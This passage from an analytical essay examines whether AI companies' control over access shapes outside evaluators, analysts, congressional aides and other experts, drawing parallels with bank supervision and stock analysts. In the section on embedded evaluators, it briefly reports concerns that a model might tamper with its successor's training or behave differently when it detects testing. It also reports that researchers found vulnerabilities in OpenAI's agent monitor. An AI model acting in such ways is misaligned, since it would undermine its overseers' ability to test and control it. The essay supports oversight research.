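Some of this looks like deference, but officials also had a legal reason for restraint. Silva told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because he didn't want the Fed to assert powers it lacked. Officials who thought they had no authority to stop the deal could have let it go without feeling any loyalty to Goldman.

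Segarra mainly disagreed with her superiors about whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not. A Goldman executive had told regulators there was "no one policy per se", and another had said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Silva pointed to a section on conflicts in the bank's code of conduct. Two former examiners with compliance expertise told ProPublica that the code would not meet the Federal Reserve's guidance. In a tense meeting, Silva asked Segarra why they couldn't just say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. She wouldn't change her conclusion, though she said her superiors were free to overrule it. Silva fired her about a week later.

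The New York Fed (2014) rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her purely for her performance. It added that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits, and she appealed. In the recordings, she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt, which offers some support for her superiors' complaints about her manner, though a former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air".

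Dudley told senators that a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve had "fully vetted" Segarra's finding before overruling it, Truthout reported. In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) described the same committee as a safeguard against capture because it prevents any one person or regional bank from making an important decision alone. The committee may have corrected an inexperienced examiner's mistake, or it may have engaged in the kind of consensus-seeking that Beim had warned about. The recordings don't show which, and the answer depends partly on how strictly one reads the guidance.

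When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the New York Fed of telling its investigator to back off, Dudley replied that the tapes did not show it "not working correctly", according to Legal News (2014). He could also point to 36 public enforcement actions since 2009 against institutions the New York Fed supervised, with $1.2 billion in fines. Those figures show that it sometimes punished banks, but not how often it let misconduct pass. But ProPublica reported similar frustrations among examiners at JPMorgan, which makes it less likely that the trouble at Goldman was only a clash of personalities.

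The recordings show how the supervisors behaved but very little of what Goldman did to influence them, so they fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. They also don't show that the supervisors identified with bankers. Beim thought the supervisors were timid because officials wanted to get on with their bosses and because bright mid-career regulators all had some hope of a better-paid job in the industry.

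Beim also thought that regulators deferred to banks because they needed bankers' help to understand what the banks were doing. As a banker around 1980, he had spent several hours explaining swaps, then a new kind of contract, to a team from the New York Fed. The team still understood swaps far less well than the bankers who worked with them every day. Beim told the senators that a regulator can demand documents, but bankers explain what the documents mean only if the relationship is cooperative. An examiner who needs a bank's staff to keep talking to her might therefore go easy on the bank, even if she dislikes it.

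## What happens when a company can grant or withdraw access?

Bank examiners can demand a bank's documents, but Beim thought they deferred to bankers partly because they needed help to understand those documents. Stock analysts have no such power, and executives can refuse their calls. Most outside experts who want to see inside an AI company are in the same position as stock analysts, but researchers have much better data on the analysts.

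### Analysts and the executives they rate

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 365 of these analysts, who found private conversations with a company's managers more useful than their own primary research or the company's latest filings. An executive who stops talking to an analyst can therefore make the analyst's job much harder.

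In *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, Westphal and Clement (2008) found that bad news about a company prompted its executives to do personal and professional favours for analysts, and that these favours made a downgrade less likely. Executives tended to give analysts less access after a negative rating. Other analysts who saw this could learn that a negative rating might reduce their own access.

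The International Business Times reported that the research relied on surveys and interviews with analysts and chief executives from 2000 to 2004. It depends on people's own accounts of favours, and some people may have preferred not to mention them. Executives may also have done favours mainly for analysts who already liked them. But the timing makes the result more convincing, because favours that follow bad news come when a downgrade is most likely.

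Analysts can also treat companies leniently when those companies have done nothing for them. Brokerages often belong to firms that underwrite share offerings, which means helping companies sell new shares, and underwriters invite each other to share this work. *Does Reciprocity Affect Analysts’ Incentives to Release Timely Information?* examined analysts at firms that relied on other major underwriters for these invitations. The analysts were slower to release negative information about those underwriters' clients, even though their own firms earned no fees from the clients. Counting favourable and unfavourable reports could miss this delay, because the analysts did eventually release the bad news.

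Executives can also reward friendly analysts with better information. Chen and Matsumoto (2006) tested this by using the accuracy of an analyst's profit forecasts as a sign of what managers had told the analyst. After analysts issued new recommendations, accuracy improved more for those whose recommendations were favourable than for those whose recommendations were less favourable. The difference appeared in data from before late 2000 but not afterwards.

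Analysts also have reasons to be critical. Analysts surveyed by Brown and colleagues said that issuing forecasts and recommendations far below everyone else's often increased their credibility with investors. An analyst who only praises companies may keep access to them but lose the clients who pay for the research.

### The rule against selective disclosure

The change in 2000 was probably due to Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced that October. Until then, a company could tell a few favoured analysts about its coming results before it told everyone else. Under the rule, a company that deliberately gives important non-public information to analysts or investors must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within a day.

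Research on analysts' university ties suggests that the rule worked. Lauren Cohen of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior figure at a company they covered. Investors earned more by following these analysts' advice to buy that company's shares than by following their advice on companies where they had no such tie. IR Impact's *How social networks affect analyst recommendations* (2010) reports that this premium fell to almost zero in the United States after the rule. In the United Kingdom, where the disclosure rules did not change during the study period, it was 24% a year. Cohen said the regulation had "basically squashed the information being transferred through this connection".

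The British comparison helps because many other events affected American analysts in those years, including the collapse of technology shares and a series of scandals over biased research. But the two countries differ in other ways, so the 24% doesn't show what the American premium would have been without the rule.

Regulation FD restricts what executives can tell an analyst in private, but it does not require them to treat analysts equally. They can still take one analyst's call and ignore another's. Westphal and Clement studied a period that fell mostly after the rule took effect, and they still found that favours and access mattered.

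A rule like Regulation FD would be difficult to write for AI companies, because some of what evaluators need to see is too sensitive to publish. Regulation FD allows companies to share secrets with people who agree to keep them confidential, and AI evaluators usually have to agree to do so.

### How access can mislead

Cohen and his colleagues found the school-tie premium on recommendations to buy but not on recommendations to sell. Managers may have been more willing to share good news with their friends than bad news, and even a mild preference of this kind can mislead a careful listener.

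Suppose an AI company has 100 findings about the safety of a model, half of them favourable. It shares 90% of the favourable findings and 60% of the unfavourable ones with a visiting expert. She sees 45 favourable findings and 30 unfavourable ones, so 60% of what she sees is favourable. If she assumes these findings are a fair sample, she will think better of the model than the full evidence justifies, even though every finding she saw was true and the company shared most of the unfavourable ones.

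The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two rates:

*odds the expert sees = true odds × (share of favourable findings disclosed ÷ share of unfavourable findings disclosed)*

The true odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio of the two rates is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so she sees odds of 1.5 to 1. To correct for this, she would have to know both rates, and therefore how much the company had held back. Seeing more findings chosen in the same way would not help, because 60% would still be favourable and she would become more confident in the wrong answer. She would do better if she could search the company's records herself.

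A company can also affect the debate by choosing who keeps access. Suppose 100 experts have access to a company and half of them are critics. Every year, 20% of the critics and 5% of the others lose access, and nobody replaces them.

| | Critics with access | Others with access | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| After two years | 32 | 45.1 | 41% |
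| After three years | 25.6 | 42.9 | 37% |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind, so the shift comes entirely from selection. The company may not have intended it, since some critics might leave because they dislike the confidentiality terms. But a journalist who surveyed the insiders every year would find the group steadily friendlier to the company, and might conclude that seeing the company up close reassures people.

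The rates in both examples are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones at any AI company.

### What AI companies offer outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, an outside evaluator known for testing whether models deceive their users, points out that a model could cause serious harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.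 It has a stake in this proposal because it was already preparing to do such work.

In October 2026, Anthropic began to give six METR employees this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compared the team to resident bank examiners, although a bank cannot remove its examiners.

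Donors fund METR's work. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Companies do let it run their models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR writes its own conclusions, but Anthropic controls how much METR's staff can see and could end the arrangement. Ending it would be embarrassing, because in September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to hosting evaluators. Anthropic also signed a voluntary White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

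Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

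Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company. When it announced the deal, Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. Stanciuc adds that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company may see or must report. For now, each company works out these terms with the evaluators it has chosen.

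OpenAI's terms are similar to those METR has at Anthropic. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. METR's rule against company money also applies here. OpenAI chose the four and could decline to renew their agreements.

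A company's right to ask for a delay may matter more than it seems. The analysts who depended on other underwriters released bad news late rather than suppressing it. A warning about an AI model is much less useful if it appears after the company has released the model, even if the company removed nothing from the warning.

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since GPT-4 and says it lets them apply their own methods, which makes it harder for the company to steer the results. It also coordinated the assessments of GPT-5 across a set of risk areas, so testers had less control over which risks to examine than over how to examine them.

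### Redactions and vetoes

Companies have given METR different rights in different projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot study of AI agents inside four companies. In a much smaller project, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that predated the October announcement. The third row covers METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

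| METR's project | What METR saw | The companies' rights | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, February to March | The four companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and other material | To approve which non-public facts METR could disclose | Nothing important, except where the report noted it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
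| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | To redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and his colleagues might have avoided material they expected the company to cut, but the simpler explanation is that a short review of one document contained few secrets. The November assessment covered training methods, computing power and forecasts for a future model, so it had far more to redact. Evaluators with deeper access may often have to leave more out of their published reports.

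For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This partly solves the problem of the expert who sees 60% favourable findings, because readers at least learn that important evidence is missing, though not what it was. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

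One redaction concerned whether the acceleration would continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had removed its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. He wanted fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Congress could then see the evidence without Anthropic's permission.

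### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has criticised Anthropic several times while depending on it for access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

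METR's criticism of the August risk report was more specific. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

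The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, and the data could not reliably distinguish them. METR's own estimate of the acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, provided it is plausible that AI caused the increase. Readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was below the threshold, while readers of the private version would have been much less sure.

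METR published this comparison of the two versions only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. If METR had wanted to please Anthropic, it could easily have said nothing about the wording.

Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment. She concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The company had just told investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days after her post, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The change doesn't show that METR or Cotra persuaded the company, which might have been about to revise its position anyway.

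This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access, but the criticism did Anthropic little harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Amodei had already warned publicly that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The finding that Anthropic's research had become twice as fast may have appealed to prospective investors. A harder test would be whether METR kept its access after saying that Anthropic should not release a profitable model.

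METR's relationship with OpenAI supports the same conclusion. METR's *Updates* describes how one of its employees and a colleague from another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results on 22 October. The following month, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, seven months before Anthropic gave METR deeper access. But companies have good reason to welcome this kind of criticism, because it helps them fix their systems.

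These examples may also suffer from selection bias. METR is prominent partly because companies keep working with it. If another evaluator had lost its access after a harsh report, or had never been invited because a company expected a harsh report, outsiders would probably hear much less about it.

### Would evaluators hold back to keep their access?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

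Other critics go further and say that evaluators avoid opposing companies in public because they would lose access to the models. Some cite private conversations with people at these organisations, which outsiders can't check. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, conceded part of the argument in an interview, saying that METR's early evaluations, done under confidentiality agreements, were not meaningful oversight.

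METR replies that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority and that independent funding helps to keep its research accurate. It tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. Gyges could quote METR on its social ties only because METR had published them. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that it understated the problem. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it would not be able to veto METR's reports, which answers one worry about the arrangement but not the complaint that the company can end it.

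Defenders of evaluators also argue that few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked at AI companies or have friends there. Barring all of them would leave the work to people who might miss problems. This is a reasonable defence of hiring them, but their friendships could still have an effect. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. If other people can repeat a test, they don't have to trust that the evaluator is impartial. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

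Independent funding solves only part of the problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could presumably afford the tokens it now gets free, but it could not buy Anthropic's training data or the right to interview Anthropic's staff. A well-funded evaluator without access could still test public models, but it could not have compared the public and private versions of the August report.

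METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This makes it less dependent on any one of them, and a company that shut it out would look bad beside competitors that did not. But each company can see how METR treats the others. The underwriting study found that analysts softened their treatment of companies that paid them nothing, because they wanted to stay on good terms with someone else. An evaluator might similarly hesitate to publish a harsh report on one developer while negotiating for access to another.

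Nobody has tested whether a company's control over access changes what evaluators conclude. Researchers could compare the conclusions of reviews where a company controls access with those of reviews where a government or court compels the company to cooperate. They could also ask evaluators to record their conclusions before negotiations over publication begin, then check what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues came close to this when they stated that the publication process had improved their methodology and led to small changes in wording and clarity, but had not changed any of their conclusions. A record of the draft would let others verify such statements, though it would not show what the evaluators had chosen to leave out of it.

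## Which events and trips do AI companies host or pay for?

Most people whose opinions on AI matter to policymakers see AI companies only briefly, perhaps on a tour, at a dinner or during two days of talks. Outside evaluators are an exception, and may work inside a company for weeks or months. Trips for congressional staff are the best documented, because House aides who accept privately funded travel have to file the agenda, the guest list and the costs.

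### Three days in Austin

On 26 May 2026, aides from the House of Representatives flew to Austin, Texas, as guests of the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), lobbies for technology companies. The House Clerk's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) includes an agenda that the institute updated after the trip, so it is a better record of what the aides did than the plan they received beforehand.

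The institute invited more than 70 aides, and ten went. Three were lawyers for the Energy and Commerce Committee, which does much of the House's work on AI. One was a senior policy adviser to the Republican whip, and another was legislative director for Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI task force. The rest worked for the committees on homeland security, foreign affairs and competition with China, or were chiefs of staff to Republican members.

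The institute reported spending $1,774.31 on one of the committee lawyers: $1,121.95 on transport, $422.90 on two nights in a hotel and $229.46 on meals. If the others cost about the same, the whole group's travel expenses came to less than $18,000.

| Day | Stop | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Google | 75 | Chips, data centres, energy, self-driving cars |
| | Dinner with speakers from Nvidia, Zoom and ITI | 120 | The "American tech stack" |
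| Wednesday | University of Texas supercomputing centre | 45 | Computing for research |
| | Schneider Electric, at a soccer stadium | 60 | Energy and the power grid |
| | Dell | 80 | Business uses of AI |
| | Lunch at a baseball stadium | 80 | AI in sport |
| | Amazon warehouse | 45 | Robots and logistics |
| | Applied Materials | 80 | Equipment for making chips |
| | University of Texas robotics laboratory | 40 | Robotics research |
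| | Dinner at Cisco | 115 | Security of AI infrastructure |
| Thursday | AMD | 130 | Chip design and testing |
| | Samsung | 140 | Chip manufacturing |

The aides spent 85 minutes of the nearly 17-hour programme at the university. Four of the 34 speakers on the agenda worked for the university, and the others worked for companies, baseball clubs or ITI. About a third of the speakers worked in public policy or government affairs. The university researchers were there to show their computers and robots, not to assess the industry. No speaker came from a consumer group, a trade union or an organisation that campaigns on AI risk.

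None of the session descriptions mentions AI regulation or catastrophic risk. Cisco's dinner covered security, and the Amazon tour was meant to address worker safety and automation's effect on jobs. The tour's only listed speaker was a senior operations manager.

The institute told the House that its mission is to educate people about how technology affects daily life, economic growth and innovation. It described the aides as professionals who work on technology policy and said the trip would deepen their understanding of how chips, data and software fit together. A visit to a chip factory probably teaches a lawyer something a briefing paper can't. But the first item on the agenda, a talk on the airport shuttle, introduced the institute's mission as demonstrating the "tangible, everyday benefits" of technology and AI, a narrower aim than explaining how they work.

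The institute also said that it alone was paying for the trip, and that no other organisation had given money intended to finance it. The companies contributed their premises and their employees' time. Google lists ITI among the groups that received the most substantial contributions from its US policy team in 2025. The institute's statement can still be true, because a company can support a trade association without paying for a particular trip by the association's institute.

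The trip attracted attention because on 4 June, a week after the aides came home, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a federal AI law. It would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. ITI, which had lobbied for federal law to override state rules, praised the draft, while Public Citizen criticised it for stripping states of their authority.

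Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, an investigation for the news site Sludge, that the institute had flown a dozen aides to Austin. The filing lists twelve, but according to a footnote, two of them accepted and then did not attend. One of the two worked for Valerie Foushee, another co-chair of the Democrats' AI task force.

The link to the bill is also weaker than the headline suggests. The institute invited two of Obernolte's aides, but neither appears among those who travelled, and it invited nobody from Trahan's office. The committee lawyers who did go may well have worked on the draft, but it was 269 pages long, so much of it was probably written before the trip.

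### San Francisco and Los Angeles

The Innovative Future Collective's trip to San Francisco in June 2025 had a more varied programme. The House Committee on Ethics approved a plan that began with lunch at Zipline, a drone delivery company. The aides would then hear Sam Altman and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li at a conference run by Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. On the second day they would visit Stanford's AI laboratory and a public hospital that uses AI, then spend the afternoon at Anthropic and attend a dinner about AI in defence.

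Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, was scheduled to speak at the first dinner, with 15 minutes for remarks and 30 for questions. The dinner, the Stanford laboratory and the hospital together took up five and a half hours of the nearly 13-hour programme. Unlike Hendrycks, nobody on the Austin agenda appears to have worked on AI risk for a living.

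This was only a plan, and it may have changed. In Austin, Google and Samsung both sent entirely different speakers from the ones the institute had listed. The planned flights, hotel and two dinners in San Francisco came to about $1,400 per aide, not counting buses and other meals.

Another aide's papers for the same trip give a different guest list. The House Clerk's *House Invitee List* has 28 names, compared with 23 in the first filing, and includes three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. They were the commission's chief technology officer, a senior adviser to its chairman and a lawyer who advised one of its commissioners. Their invitations show that the organisers wanted to reach people who enforce the law as well as people who help write it, though they don't prove that the three officials went. The reason listed for inviting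 every guest is that their official duties "encompass AI topics".

The agenda for the collective's trip to Los Angeles in February 2026 listed no speakers from outside industry. The trip cost $1,686 per aide, according to a filing published by the House Clerk (2026). The aides visited the drone maker AeroVironment, Disney, Universal Studios, the data company Snowflake and BadVR, a start-up that makes virtual-reality software, all in one day. Their hotel on Sunset Boulevard cost $299 a night, more than the federal government's allowance for the city. The collective said it chose the hotel because it needed a safe area, room for the whole group and a place to brief them.

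A counsel for the Energy and Commerce Committee wrote on his form that he worked on AI regulation and that the trip would show him important uses of AI, which is a sensible reason to go. His hosts didn't necessarily all want the same thing. Disney's presentation was to cover protecting creators' rights, and film studios and AI developers often disagree about copyright, so the aides may have heard arguments at Disney that an AI developer wouldn't have made.

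Some aides appear on these lists more than once. Lieu's legislative director went to Los Angeles in February and to Austin in May. The Energy and Commerce counsel who went to Los Angeles had been on the invitation list for San Francisco the previous year, as had one of the committee lawyers who went to Austin. Drug company lunches show a similar pattern, as doctors who accepted one payment usually received more payments within a year. A study that looked at each trip separately would miss any effect that builds up over several trips.

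### Who pays the sponsors

The Innovative Future Collective doesn't disclose its donors, but *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026) found that Google and Amazon both name it among the organisations they fund. The amounts they give are not public. Executives from both companies regularly take part in the collective's programmes.

Two consultants who raise money for Democratic Senate candidates founded the collective in December 2024. It has taken aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Moore reports that in London they stayed at a five-star hotel on Grosvenor Square. Its hosts have included Meta and the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril.

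The collective, most of whose advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists, calls its trips educational and told Sludge that it "does not engage in advocacy". That may be true in the sense that nobody on a tour asks an aide to support a particular bill. But its mission, as described on its page on the recruitment site Idealist, *Innovative Future Collective*, includes letting lawmakers "know [AI's] potential to responsibly revolutionize industry". Because the collective starts from that conclusion about AI, it will probably choose examples that support it.

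Center Forward, a centrist group that also keeps its donors secret, has run trips that deal more directly with policy. Shaw (2026), in *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs*, describes three trips for House aides that began on 29 July 2026, as Congress left for its August recess. The trip to Seattle was largely about AI and the energy it needs. At Salesforce, a business software company, executives briefed the aides on how Congress should set limits on AI. Salesforce has disclosed giving Center Forward $55,000 in 2025 and $70,000 in the first five months of 2026. Amazon, which also funds the group, showed the aides its delivery drones and discussed drone safety rules.

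The money is easier to trace here than in Austin, because two of the companies that hosted the aides had also funded the group that flew them there. This does not prove that either company's donation paid for the flights.

House forms ask sponsors to explain why they invited each guest. Center Forward wrote that it invited a policy adviser to Trahan for his "insights on negotiations for federal regulatory frameworks governing frontier artificial intelligence". The wording may mean little, since sponsors have to write something. But if he attended and shared those insights, the companies could have learned about the negotiations from him while teaching him about AI.

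A year earlier, Center Forward had organised a conference in Vancouver, mainly for House chiefs of staff and mainly about trade with Canada. The agenda in the House Clerk's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for that trip includes 80 minutes at Meta's office on Canada's proposed AI law. The speaker, a public policy manager at Meta, was the only person listed for the session. He presumably knew the proposal well, but his employer had an interest in how governments regulate AI.

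Company visits are now a regular part of the congressional recess. Moore (2025) reported in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that aides joined Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX for tours and conferences in August 2025. Moore added that these trips typically lack balance from watchdog groups. The Austin and Los Angeles agendas fit that description. The San Francisco plan fits it less well because it includes one dinner speaker, a modest counterweight to two days of demonstrations.

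### How many trips there are

The best count of AI trips is more than two years old. LegiStorm (2024), a company that tracks congressional staff, found 24 trips in 2022 that listed AI as a purpose, about 80 in 2023 and 89 in the first part of 2024. Sponsors spent nearly $500,000 on those 89 trips, over $350,000 more than in all of 2023.

LegiStorm must have been counting travellers rather than events, because all 24 trips in 2022 were to a single training course on AI at Stanford University. The later figures include sponsors of every kind, not only AI companies. Microsoft and a women's network both appeared as new sponsors in 2024, when Stanford was still running its course. The rise shows that more aides were travelling to learn about AI, but not how many of them were learning about it from AI companies.

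Spending grew much faster than the number of trips. The average trip cost about $5,600 in 2024, compared with less than $1,900 in 2023. This may be partly because some of the 2024 trips went to Ireland and Italy.

LegiStorm does not appear to have published a newer count for AI. JNS's *Israel tops list of privately funded congressional travel destinations in 2026* (2026) reports that privately funded congressional travel on all subjects came to about $1.62 million in the first four months of 2026. More than a quarter of that went on trips to Israel. The four largest sponsors, a Republican group, the Aspen Institute and two organisations that take lawmakers to Israel, accounted for about half the spending. AI companies and their allies have therefore adopted a practice that many other interests already used, and they were not the biggest spenders.

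It would be fairly simple to make a newer count of AI trips from the House and Senate filings. To be useful here, the count would need to separate trips run by universities from those run by industry groups, and record how many speakers came from outside the industry. The filings for the Austin, San Francisco and Los Angeles trips all contain that information, or at least the details as planned before the trip.

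### Anthropic's meetings with clergy and scholars

Anthropic hosted a two-day summit for Christian leaders at its San Francisco headquarters at the end of March 2026. About 15 guests came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. According to Brussels Signal, which drew on reporting by the Washington Post, the programme included a private dinner with senior Anthropic researchers.

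The company wanted advice on how Claude should behave. The guests discussed what it should tell people who were grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and how it should regard being shut down. They also considered whether an AI system could be called a "child of God". Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, said the main question was what it means to give someone a moral formation.

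Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, was one of the guests who left convinced of Anthropic's sincerity. She said that a year earlier she would not have called it "a company that cares about religious ethics". Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, said that Anthropic was growing something without fully knowing how it would turn out, and concluded that developers must build ethical thinking into it.

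McGuire had already contributed to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. He was therefore a collaborator as well as a guest, and people who have helped write a document usually have some stake in its success. But his contribution may equally be why he was worth inviting, since he knew what the company was trying to do.

Anthropic had not commented publicly on the summit when the first reports appeared in April. In its May announcement, the company described a wider series of talks with religious and cross-cultural groups and said it had sought people from across the political spectrum. It hoped to share its own view of AI and the risks, and to learn how good character forms and how it can hold up under pressure.

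Anthropic's wish to learn was sincere, since the talks led to the experiment with ethical reminders for Claude. Its wish to share its own view means the meetings could also affect opinion on AI risk, but the direction isn't obvious. The ITI Institute wanted its guests to see the benefits of technology. Anthropic says publicly that powerful AI is dangerous, so its guests might come away more worried about AI in general but also more trusting of Anthropic. A survey that measured only how dangerous they think AI is would miss any increase in trust.

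Anthropic also had reason to value the goodwill of respected outsiders. It had refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Nothing in the accounts of the summit suggests that the company asked its guests for support.

So far, the talks have mostly been about Claude's character, which is only loosely related to whether AI companies are managing catastrophic risks well. The next talks may be more relevant. Anthropic plans to meet legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and expects many of the conversations to turn to how AI is changing work, institutions and the distribution of power. Legislators and journalists are likely to consult some of the same people on those subjects.

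Much less information is public about these meetings than about congressional trips. No filing lists who was invited to the March summit, who declined or what it cost, and the public learned of it only because participants talked to a newspaper.

### Dinners and policy networks

The same difficulty applies to most private dinners, sponsored conferences and fellowships. When a company invites an academic or a think tank analyst, usually neither the company nor the guest has to report it to a public office. The known examples are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is.

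Altman had a private dinner with members of Congress in 2023, around the time of a notably friendly hearing. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said the tone of the hearing reflected how effective such intimate events had been. She may be right, but one hearing isn't enough to tell whether the dinner caused the friendly tone.

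Companies can also build longer relationships with people early in their careers. Google's Next Gen programme is an older example, though it was not about AI. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, used a list dated 2020 and other public documents to identify 87 participants, 49 of whom had ties to policy-related organisations, including lobbying firms, federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. An invitation to participants included suggested talking points in defence of Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Google wanted to keep the law.

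Asking participants to make a company's case is advocacy, whatever else the programme taught them. It differs from a factory tour, where guests don't have to say anything afterwards. A company-funded fellowship that placed people in government would raise a further problem, because the fellows might be working on rules for their own funder.

Hosts of almost every kind say they are educating people about a difficult subject. West objects that technology executives encourage the belief that AI is too hard for Congress to understand, and that this shifts accountability from elected officials to the industry. But the belief is partly true, and aides who have never seen a data centre may write worse laws about them.

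Universities can also teach congressional aides about AI, and Stanford was doing so before most of the industry's trips began. A university course can cover how the technology works, what it might do and where experts disagree, without a company choosing the speakers. But aides still need a company's invitation to see an unreleased model or the inside of a chip factory.

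## Has contact with AI companies changed what experts think about risk?

No published study appears to have measured whether AI companies' tours, dinners and meetings change what guests think about AI risk, though they give companies many chances to influence them. Researchers would need to record experts' views before and after contact with a company and compare them with the views of similar experts who had no contact. There is fairly good evidence that AI companies try to steer the policy debate and weak evidence that people closer to the industry view it more favourably, but almost none on whether contact caused that difference.

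### What policy experts and journalists have noticed

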